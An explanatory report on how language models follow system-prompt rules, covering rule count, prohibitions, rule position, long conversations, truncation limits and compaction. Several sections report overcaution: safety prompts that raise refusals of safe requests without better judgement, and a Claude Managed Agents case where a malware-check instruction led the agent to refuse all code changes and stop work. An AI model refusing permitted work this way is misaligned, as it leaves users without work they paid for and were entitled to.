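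Adding rules can also reduce compliance with some rules much more than with others. When the only style rule was a limit on characters per line, Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other style rules added, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. No two of the six rules contradict each other, and Harada and colleagues don't identify what caused the drop. One of the added rules required the text of a software licence, which is ordinary prose that a model could easily write in long lines, so that rule alone may be responsible. The code still worked about as often as before, so tests that only ran the program would have missed the problem.

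### Adding one line

The weak relationships Vasileva found apply only to combinations of rules that passed her screening. She removed pairs that couldn't both hold, and in choosing her 36 kinds of rule she rejected any that fixed too many features of the answer at once. Nobody screens a real system prompt like this, and Mason found contradictions in Claude Code's just by reading it. Vasileva would probably have screened out the broadband company's pairing of "Never discuss prices" with its rule about explaining bills. Based on Anand and Chattaraj's work, a company making an edit like that should look for existing rules on the same subject, or about the same part of the answer, and test the new line together with them.

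Suppose instead that the company adds a line asking the assistant to mention the Christmas opening hours. The line conflicts with no other rule, so reading the prompt won't reveal a problem, but it could still make the assistant slightly worse at following the others. To find out, the company would have to test how well the assistant follows each existing rule. If the loss is spread evenly, deleting an obsolete rule about router colours might recover as much as deleting the new line.

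The loss depends heavily on the model. In Vasileva's tests, each extra rule cut Claude Opus 4.7's follow rate to 97.7% of its previous level, so five extra rules would reduce it by about 11%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, each extra rule cut the rate to 72.1% of its previous level, so five would reduce it by about 80%, although part of that drop seems to come from her limit on output length.

These factors probably overstate how much an added rule reduces a support assistant's compliance with the others. Every rule in the tests applied to every answer, and many were as demanding as requiring an exact number of paragraphs. In a real prompt, the rule about explaining bills doesn't apply when a customer asks how to restart a router. None of these studies measured how much a rule that doesn't apply reduces compliance with the rules that do.

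### Rewriting, reformatting and moving the rules

Anand and Chattaraj also tried to recover some of the lost performance by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of rules. The model grouped the rules by type, merged overlapping ones, stated which had priority in a conflict, and put them in a numbered checklist. A company would need to do this only once for each version of its prompt.

In sets of eight to 20 rules, the rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by an average of 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Tests on nine models from three companies showed a similar pattern, with weaker models generally gaining more. But even after rewriting, GPT-5-mini obeyed less than a third of the rules in sets of 20. Anand and Chattaraj compared the rewritten prompts only with bare lists of rules and mechanical variations on them, so a careful human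 writer might have done as well.

One of those variations padded the list with extra words, and another sorted the rules by category. Neither made much difference to GPT-5-mini, which suggests that it benefited from the rewriting itself. But with 20 rules, padding lowered Sonnet's follow rate from 62.7% to 48.6%, and sorting lowered it to 50.1%, although neither added a rule. Anand and Chattaraj don't explain why. The result suggests that even seemingly harmless filler can lower a model's follow rate.

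Vasileva also tried other remedies. Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Models could generally handle one or two more rules when they were allowed to check and revise their answers, or when they were given five attempts. The five attempts helped less than they would have if they had been independent, because models often repeated the same failure.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether the layout of rules matters, giving models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present, including an exact closing sentence and a word-count range. The rest named words to include or avoid. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules.

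| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of this drop. If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's result with ten rules implies that it obeyed each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have obeyed every rule 88% of the time with 20 rules and 77% with 40, but Eliav measured 75% and 24%. The added rules were simpler than the five fixed ones, so their difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. But the essay had a limited length, so each required word may have become harder to fit in as the list grew.

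Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. No format was reliably best. Markdown and plain text usually differed by only a point or two, in either direction, though Qwen 35B did better with plain text when there were many rules. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose follow rate with 40 rules was 18 points lower for prose than for plain text. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's notes on checking the rules.

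Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message often mattered more than the format. With 160 rules, the move raised Haiku's follow rate by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt when it approaches 40 simultaneous rules, for instance by splitting the work into steps, because rewording it is unlikely to help.

### Five thousand keywords, or seven mixed rules

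Any limit on the number of rules, such as 40, depends on the kind of rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that included up to 500 specified words. This test, called IFScale, is the source of a common claim that models can't follow more than about 150 to 200 instructions. With 500 words specified, the best model included 68% of them.

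That result is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 repeat of the test, in which newer models scored 100% with 500 keywords and GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, concludes that very detailed prompts are now practical, but warns that including keywords doesn't prove that models follow other kinds of instruction.

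That warning matters because, in Vasileva's tests, the same GPT-5.5 usually broke at least one rule when it had seven. A required word only has to appear once, anywhere in the text, whereas a rule that every sentence must be longer than the last affects the whole answer. The two results also use different measures. A follow rate of 99% on 5,000 required words leaves about 50 missing, so hardly any of those reports would have obeyed every rule.

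Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that most studies can't separate the effect of having more rules from the effect of having a different mix of rules, because a longer list also contains different rules. His own test gives the model many rules of the same kind, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 of them while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Performance fell as he added more rules, even though they can't conflict, which supports Vasileva's view that accumulation alone does harm. However, replacing words in a meaningless text is a very different task from answering customers.

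*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has the tests closest to real system prompts, with 707 tasks based on the prompts of 50 working AI agents. The average task had 1,723 words of instructions and 11.9 rules. The highest share of rules followed was 59.8%, and the highest share of tasks in which every rule was followed was 27.2%. If failures had been independent, a model that followed each rule 59.8% of the time would have followed all 12 in only about 0.2% of answers. Failures must therefore have been concentrated in some of the tasks, perhaps the longer ones, so multiplying the rates for individual rules doesn't work here as it does for Harada's compatible rules.

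Qi and colleagues also found that models were much worse at following rules with a condition attached. OpenAI's o1-mini obeyed 59.8% of plain rules but only 37.5% of conditional ones. When the researchers removed the conditions from the conditional rules a model had broken, the model obeyed more than 30% of them, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. This is a problem for careful hotfixes. "If a customer asks about a discount, check the current list" is a better rule than "Never discuss prices", but the model first has to recognise that the customer is asking about a discount.

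Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still struggle when rules accumulate over a conversation. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks that a program could check. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

| Study | Newest models in the main tests | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compatible mixed rules, up to 12 |
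| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Mostly words to include or avoid, up to 160 |
| Arize | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Words to include, 5,000 or more |
| *ComplexIF* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Mixed rules over several turns |
| Anand and Chattaraj | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini | Mixed rules, some incompatible, up to 20 |
| Harada and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3-0324, o3-mini | Compatible mixed rules, up to 10 |
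| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GLM-Z1-32B | Rules from real agents, 11.9 on average |

None of these studies tested a Claude Fable or GPT-6 model, so their exact limits probably no longer hold for the strongest systems. Companies that run support assistants on smaller, cheaper models have more reason to rely on these figures. Even better models must follow each rule very reliably to obey every rule in a long prompt. If a model obeys each of 100 rules 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it obeys all of them in only 37% of its answers. If it obeys each rule 99.9% of the time, that share rises to 90%.

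## Whether prohibitions work, backfire or spread too far

A hotfix often starts as a prohibition, because somebody has just seen the model do something it shouldn't. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in developers' software, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of the prompts, though only 7% of all instructions were negative. System prompts seem to rely more on prohibitions. About a third of the commands that Patsakis and colleagues counted in them were negative, although the two studies count differently.

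People who distrust prohibitions have three different complaints. The broadband company's rule "Never discuss prices" may be too weak to stop the assistant from quoting a price. It may backfire, because reading the word "prices" could make the model more likely to mention them. Or it may spread too far, so that the assistant refuses to explain an invoice. A fix for one problem can make another worse. Capital letters might strengthen a weak rule, but they won't help a customer whose invoice question the assistant already refuses. The Claude Code team advised against prohibitions because it worried that Claude takes them too seriously.

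### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether prohibitions are too weak to work and whether they backfire, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana took 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each had one natural single-word answer, and then forbade that answer by name.

Rana first measured how much the model wanted to give each answer. *Semantic pressure*, written P₀, is the probability that the model's answer begins with the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. Rana then added the ban and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. The probability *p* that an answer broke the ban roughly followed this law:

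p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model would have said the word 10% of the time, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and σ gives about 6%. If it would have said the word 90% of the time, the sum is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and σ gives about 39%. The table compares the law's predictions, calculated at the middle of each range, with Rana's measurements.

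| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Violations predicted by the law | Violations measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

Even in the last row, the model obeyed the ban more than half the time. But the law describes averages, and results for individual prompts vary widely around them.

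To see whether bans were weak or backfired, Rana compared the forbidden word's probability with and without the ban. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban still contained the word, and 624 of the 2,500 prompts failed.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Lowered it by 10 points or less, or left it unchanged | 33% | 33% |
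| Lowered it by more than 10 points | 40% | 54% |

When a ban fails, the usual cause is therefore weak suppression rather than backfire. The percentages imply that the ban raised the word's probability in about 170 failures and 240 successes, so the model still avoided the word in most of the cases where the ban backfired. Some of these increases may be meaningless, because the table counts any rise, however small, and Rana's calculations contain a little numerical noise.

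Backfire matters most for words the model would rarely have used. In the lowest range of pressure, the ban reduced the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 41 in the 62 failures. Across the whole group, the two effects almost exactly cancel. If other models behave the same way, a company that bans a word its assistant rarely uses may gain nothing and occasionally cause the assistant to use it.

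Rana also looked inside the model to find where the ban takes effect. Qwen2.5-7B calculates each token in 28 layers, each of which adds to a running result. With or without the ban, the forbidden word has almost no probability until the last six layers. For high-pressure prompts, its probability without the ban was about the same whether the ban later succeeded (93%) or failed (94%). Adding the ban cut this to 22% in the successes but only to 86% in the failures. In the last layers, the components that supply learned associations push towards the word, while attention, which carries information from the instruction, pushes slightly against it. In the failures, the push towards the word was stronger and attention's push against it was weaker.

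To check that the late layers matter, Rana ran prompts with the ban but replaced one layer's running result with the result from a run without the ban. Replacing the early layers' results changed nothing. In cases where the model had obeyed the ban, replacing the last layer's result raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points, so that layer's result had been keeping the probability down.

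The model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance can't be what separates them, though it is a popular explanation for backfire. The first version of Rana's paper lacked this comparison. Rana has since corrected several errors and rerun all the experiments.

The exact percentages apply to one small model that is now several generations old. They also depend on the prompts, which Rana selected to cover the whole range of pressure. The task was unusually hard because the forbidden word was the only good answer, whereas a support assistant that mustn't mention an expired discount has plenty of other good answers.

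More broadly, a ban is probably still harder to follow when it opposes a strong habit. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming. Models followed rules that matched their usual way of writing code more than 99% of the time, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it.

### Forbidden words in a party game

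Naming a forbidden word doesn't usually make a model say it, judging by tests with Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using the related words printed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 194 cards from the Italian edition. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34.0% of descriptions by the small model Gemma 3 happened to obey the rules. Listing the words and forbidding them raised this to 91.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 24.7% to 72.2% without reasoning, and reached 97.4% when it could reason before answering.

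This is much better than Rana's results for obvious answers, probably because a player who can't say "beach" can still talk about sand. Reasoning also let the model plan around the list. Rana's model had to produce its single word immediately, so its failure rate may not be a good estimate for current reasoning models.

Candussio and colleagues also enforced the ban with code. One version blocked every token that could begin a forbidden or closely related word, and 98.5% of Gemma's descriptions then obeyed the rules. The reasoning version of gpt-oss did worse than with a prompt alone (92.3%), mostly because it sometimes revealed the word it was supposed to describe, which neither the code nor the prompt had forbidden.

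The study also gives a hint that a prohibition can spread beyond the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues had both models guess the hidden words from the descriptions, and counted how often the right word was among the guesser's ten most likely answers. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the right word was in the top ten for 11.3% of those written with the forbidden words listed in the prompt, and for 17.0% of those written while code rejected each forbidden word. They suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes too cautious and writes vaguer clues. Similarly, the broadband company's assistant might never quote an old discount but answer every question about money with generalities.

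### A second task and a long conversation

Two studies from the spring of 2026 seem to disagree about whether prohibitions fail easily. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a writing task with one formatting rule, with and without an unrelated task in the same message. The models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time without the extra task, and 79% to 84% of the time when the extra task was a maths problem.

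Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. None of the three models became less likely to obey a ban on certain words, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 became less likely to obey a ban on commas, by 11 points. By contrast, DeepSeek's compliance fell by 50 points on a rule to end with an exact phrase, and Llama-3.3's fell by 50 points on a rule requiring JSON. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban on commas at every token but has to remember a closing phrase until the end.

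Some requirements may have been counted as lost because it was unclear where they applied. A model could put the closing phrase at the end of the article and then solve the maths problem below it, which the checking program would count as a failure. The bans don't have this ambiguity, because a comma is a violation wherever it appears. The figures for individual rules are also rough. Each comes from six prompts run three times, so one answer changes the result by nearly 6 points.

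Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Twelve models worked through a scripted conversation about a faulty web application. In the second turn, they read a file containing three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, they received a request for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage recorded results for each rule for only four models. The table shows how often those four obeyed at turns 5 and 25.

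| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
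| Start with a status label | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit label | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. But most of the decay was in the ban on bullet points, though Mistral also began using code blocks. The other prohibitions mostly held, and Qwen followed one of the requirements poorly throughout. A more cautious reading is that models gradually return to strong habits. They tend to fill documents like incident reports with bullets, whereas they can easily avoid the word "however".

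Habit alone can't explain these results, because commas are also a strong habit and Mittal's models mostly avoided them. Mittal put the rule in the same message as the tasks, and the model answered once, whereas in Gamage's test the rule was many turns back and the model could see its own earlier answers. A model that has used bullets once may copy its own example, which Gamage acknowledges could have inflated the failure rates. So a model can follow a prohibition despite a distracting task and still become less likely to follow it over a long conversation.

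The models in Gamage's experiment broke rules that were still in the context window, so this failure differs from software dropping a prohibition when it summarises a conversation. The rules came from a file that the model opened during the conversation, and models may treat such a file as less authoritative than a system prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well models follow rules in a system prompt.

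Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but none of the experiment's three conditions included a repeat. Mittal tested a reminder within a single message. With one rule, it raised compliance to 90–100%, although the reminder version also marked the rule as important and dropped the original writing task. With several rules, the same reminder's effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20.

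### Refusing more, or judging better

A safety instruction that increases refusals can look like a success if a company tests only dangerous requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated two reasons refusals might rise. A model may get better at distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones, or it may become more likely to refuse both.

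They gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt. Some prompts told the model to refuse anything that might enable harm, for example, and others told it to answer directly whenever it safely could. For each model and prompt, they counted the share of unsafe requests it refused (H) and the share of safe requests it refused by mistake (FA). They then calculated two scores:

- d′ = z(H) − z(FA), which is higher when the model separates safe and unsafe requests better
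- c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)], which is lower when the model is readier to refuse

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The prompts mainly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 with the prompts about answering and 0.302 with the prompts about refusing. It fell in all 13 models. If a model's d′ stayed at 2.4, which is close to the study's averages, that change would raise its refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and its refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%, without making it any better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

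Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague prompts with prompts that stated specific conditions, and with others that also gave a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when in doubt. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell which requests they should refuse. The evidence is thinner for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each faced only 28 to 30 requests. Another limitation is that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first sorted the answers into refusals and other responses.

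*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested models on 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Adding a safety prompt to an untrained base version of the model raised correct refusals from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised mistaken refusals from 13.2% to 24.0%. The model therefore refused 39 more unsafe requests and 27 more safe ones. By Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, so most of the change was a greater readiness to refuse. A version with extra training on refusals kept mistaken refusals between 3.6% and 9.2% across the prompts tested, which supports the case for fixing such behaviour in training.

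### Reminders that got in the way

A similar problem has appeared in a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. In *Regression*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user reported that the software attached an instruction to every file Claude read, telling it to check the file for malware. Claude spent time and tokens on the check and concluded that the file was harmless, but then took the instruction to mean that it mustn't write or change any code, and stopped work. The user still had to pay for the session. Another user got around the problem by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware.

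This closely resembles the invoice refusal. The agent applied a rule meant for malicious code to all code. In its April 2026 release notes for Claude Code 2.1.117, Anthropic said it had fixed a related but narrower fault. Helper agents had been "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning" when they ran on a different model from the main agent. This confirms that false warnings occurred, but Anthropic didn't say whether the wording of the instruction caused the refusals.

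The evidence is weaker for another of Anthropic's additions, a reminder that Claude receives in long conversations. A critical essay in UX Magazine says that the reminder tells Claude to stop praising users' ideas, look for flaws in their thinking and watch for symptoms of mental illness. Users could see in Claude's displayed reasoning that it had received these instructions. The essay complains that the reminder replaces enthusiasm with coldness and treats long conversations as suspicious. Anthropic's post about users' well-being says that the company uses the system prompt, alongside training, to guide how Claude handles sensitive conversations. That aim is reasonable, since somebody in distress may need a more careful answer than somebody editing a novel. The essay is one critic's opinion, and nobody has published a comparison of the same conversations with and without the reminder.

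Developers can also easily blame a prompt for a problem it didn't cause. When users complained that Claude Opus 4.7 was blocking ordinary programming and biology work, SC Media traced the problem to a separate classifier, a program that screens requests. In May 2026, Fortune looked into why Claude kept telling users to go to sleep. One expert suggested that a nearly full context window might lead it to wrap up the conversation, but added that only further research by Anthropic could establish the reason. A developer who deleted a safety instruction to fix either problem could lose its protection without solving the problem.

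### Wording a prohibition

The usual advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each, and keeping prohibitions for firm limits such as not exposing private data. The request for bullets is easier to check, but it is less clear whether models follow positive instructions better than prohibitions.

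*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of instructions to produce an exact number of items. One wording with "avoid" scored 20.5 points below the positive version, but another scored almost as well as the positive one. Further tests suggested that much of the difference came from sentence structure. Lengthening the positive instruction lowered its score by 6.7 points, and moving its target towards the end lowered it by 18.2. The poor "avoid" wording scored only 2.9 points below this rearranged version. A developer who turns a prohibition into a long request with its target near the end could therefore lose the benefit of positive phrasing.

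Other suggestions for positive wording remain untested. Rana proposes naming a category instead of the forbidden word, such as "Do not mention any cities" in place of a ban on "Paris". This might prevent some backfires, but it would also stop the model from mentioning other cities, such as Rome. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests spelling out the steps of the preferred method.

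Stating an exception should help when a rule would otherwise cover too much. The goblin instruction in Codex, for example, allowed the creatures when they were clearly relevant. But none of these studies compares the same prohibition with and without an exception, and Qi and colleagues found that models often misjudge whether a condition applies. The nearest evidence is Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that more specific prompts led to more refusals. Some of their prompts included an instruction to refuse when unsure, so a developer who mainly fears over-refusal might try instructing the model to answer when unsure, at least where a wrong answer would do little harm.

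The case for giving a reason with a prohibition rests on the Claude Code team's experience and on Anthropic's argument that a model can use a rule's purpose to work out unforeseen cases. The argument is good, but none of these studies tested the same prohibition with and without its reason.

The broadband company could combine all three suggestions: "Explain any charge on a customer's bill. Offer a discount only if it is on the current list, because our website still shows some that have expired." The assistant can now discuss the invoice and is forbidden only from offering old discounts. But the company has replaced one short rule with two longer ones, and the second works only if the assistant checks the list.

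## What length and length limits do to safety instructions

Like most hotfixes, the broadband company's new wording makes its prompt longer, and length can weaken a safety instruction in several ways. The model may receive the instruction but follow it less often. Software may cut the instruction off because the text exceeds a size limit, or drop it when summarising a long conversation. In each case the customer sees an assistant break a rule, but the remedies differ. For example, moving a rule to a better place in the prompt can't help if the software never loaded it.

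### Where a rule stands in the prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, made poor use of information in the middle of a long text. Accuracy was highest when the answer to a question was near the start or end, and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). This result, often called "lost in the middle", no longer describes the largest models well.

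Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 documents, placing the one that contained the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, but 6.8 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Gaps were often larger in other languages, but position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

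Models still show weak spots on harder tests. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid a school maths problem among other maths problems. When the other problems included worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about as well whether the hidden problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens or at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. Without those solutions, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the length. They may often have solved the wrong problem, since 76% of five older models' wrong answers for the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. In texts of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal score.

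The effect of an answer's position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the document, but most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it came from the middle.

These tests ask a model to find or solve something, whereas a model has to apply a rule in its system prompt without being asked about it. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such rules directly in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. They gave seven models 4,000 writing tasks, such as marketing emails, with between one and 20 rules in the system prompt. Two Llama models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed the earlier rules more reliably. Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with later ones, although Claude and Gemini peaked at the 19th rule and dropped sharply at the 20th.

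Early rules may have scored higher partly because of how the scores were calculated. The score for the first position includes prompts with only one rule, whereas the score for the 20th comes only from prompts with 20 rules, where models generally did worse. Later rules would therefore look weaker even if position made no difference. The scoring can't explain why Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later rules, so that result is more convincing. The drop at the 20th rule is based on only about 200 prompts.

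Those models are now old, and the differences between them are more useful than any single recommendation. Developers often add a hotfix at the end of the prompt because that is easiest. That position may suit one model but not another, so it's worth also trying it near the start.

### Fifty turns later

A model may follow a rule in its first answer and drop it later in the conversation, as Gamage found with the ban on bullet points. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured this in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They collected rules, such as avoiding pronouns, from real chats and removed any that models tended to follow without being told. A simulated user stated the rules and then asked a series of everyday questions. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed every rule in force. The table shows how far the success rate fell between the first turn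 and the last.

| How the user gave the rules | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | Up to 12% |

Part of the 63% arises because the first answer had one rule to obey and the last had three. But by turn 21, these conversations scored lower than those that started with three rules, so adding rules gradually seems to do some additional harm.

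In other conversations, the user replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, the success rate returned to roughly its first-turn level, even as late as turn 41, and then fell faster than before. Evidently, a model can still follow a new rule late in a long conversation. This somewhat supports repeating important rules, though Canaverde and colleagues tested new rules, not reminders of old ones.

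The rules came from the user, so the figures may not apply to a system prompt. Also, when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, so some of the late failures may involve rules that were no longer in the window.

### When the text exceeds a limit

Many products limit the length of the standing instructions a user or developer can supply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on other plans. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, have a limit of 8,000 characters. Users can't save anything longer, as one complained in *How can I increase the ceiling for GPT Instructions beyond 8000 characters*. That limit will soon matter less because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date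 for affected Enterprise workspaces.

When a file won't save, the writer at least knows about the problem, but Codex handles its AGENTS.md files differently. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads the user's general file first, then the one in the project's top folder, and works down to the folder where the user started Codex. It joins the files into one text and, by default, stops adding to it at 32 KiB, or roughly 32,000 characters of English.

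Later files override earlier ones, so the limit removes the most specific instructions, which are supposed to take priority. In one of OpenAI's examples, the file for a folder of payments code includes the rule "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel." If the general files have used up the 32 KiB, this rule never reaches the model.

Vaughan reported in March 2026, in *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem*, that Codex gave no warning on screen or in its log when it truncated instructions. Vaughan's *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns* (2026) cites a bug report from a user who had the same experience with a test version. OpenAI's documentation now lists truncated instructions under troubleshooting and advises raising the limit or dividing the text between folders. It also suggests asking Codex which instruction files are active, but users will only ask if they already suspect that something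 is missing.

pricci1 (2026) notes in *Claude Code Digest* that Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md in full. Claude also keeps its own notes on a user's corrections and preferences, but Anthropic states that only the first 200 lines or 25KB of these load at the start of a session, so Claude starts without any corrections recorded after that point.

Suppose the broadband company's assistant runs on a platform that limits prompts to 8,000 characters, and its prompt already has 7,700. The company adds a 600-character safety rule. The first half forbids the assistant from giving any advice about electrical faults. The second half makes an exception: if a router is smoking, the assistant should tell the customer to switch it off at the wall and call the emergency line. The prompt is now 300 characters too long.

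If the company puts the new rule last and the platform cuts off the end of the text without warning, the assistant receives the ban without the exception. It will then refuse to help a customer with a smoking router, and the company will be worse off than if it had never added the rule.

If the platform won't save the prompt because it is too long, an employee has to remove 300 characters. They may be tempted to cut reasons and exceptions, because the prompt still reads well without them. "Explain any charge on a customer's bill" also looks unnecessary to anyone who doesn't know it is meant to prevent the invoice refusal. Asking a model to shorten the prompt is risky too. Vaughan's *Control Under Compression* (2026) describes a study in which compressing an agent's standing instructions could make it lose safety policies or stop using its tools. The employee would do better to remove an obsolete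 rule, such as the one about router colours.

A company that uses a model through an API can usually write a much longer prompt, but cost and speed still discourage it. A 600-character rule is about 150 tokens, and the model processes it on every turn, so the rule adds 7.5 million input tokens a day across 10,000 five-turn conversations. Software can reduce this cost by storing the calculations for an opening that doesn't change. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer text also slows down each new token the model writes. One rule makes little difference, but there is a danger that somebody will later have to shorten a slow, expensive prompt without knowing which sentences matter for safety.

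### What compaction keeps

Rules can also disappear during compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual method:

1. The software keeps track of how many tokens the conversation contains.
2. When the total reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far.
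3. The software discards the conversation and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on until it reaches the threshold again. The model then writes a new summary from the old summary and whatever has happened since.

The system prompt normally survives compaction unchanged, because the software supplies it again word for word. An instruction that the user typed, or that the agent read in a file, survives only if the summary repeats it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company rules in different places and then compacted the conversations. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule had come from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message.

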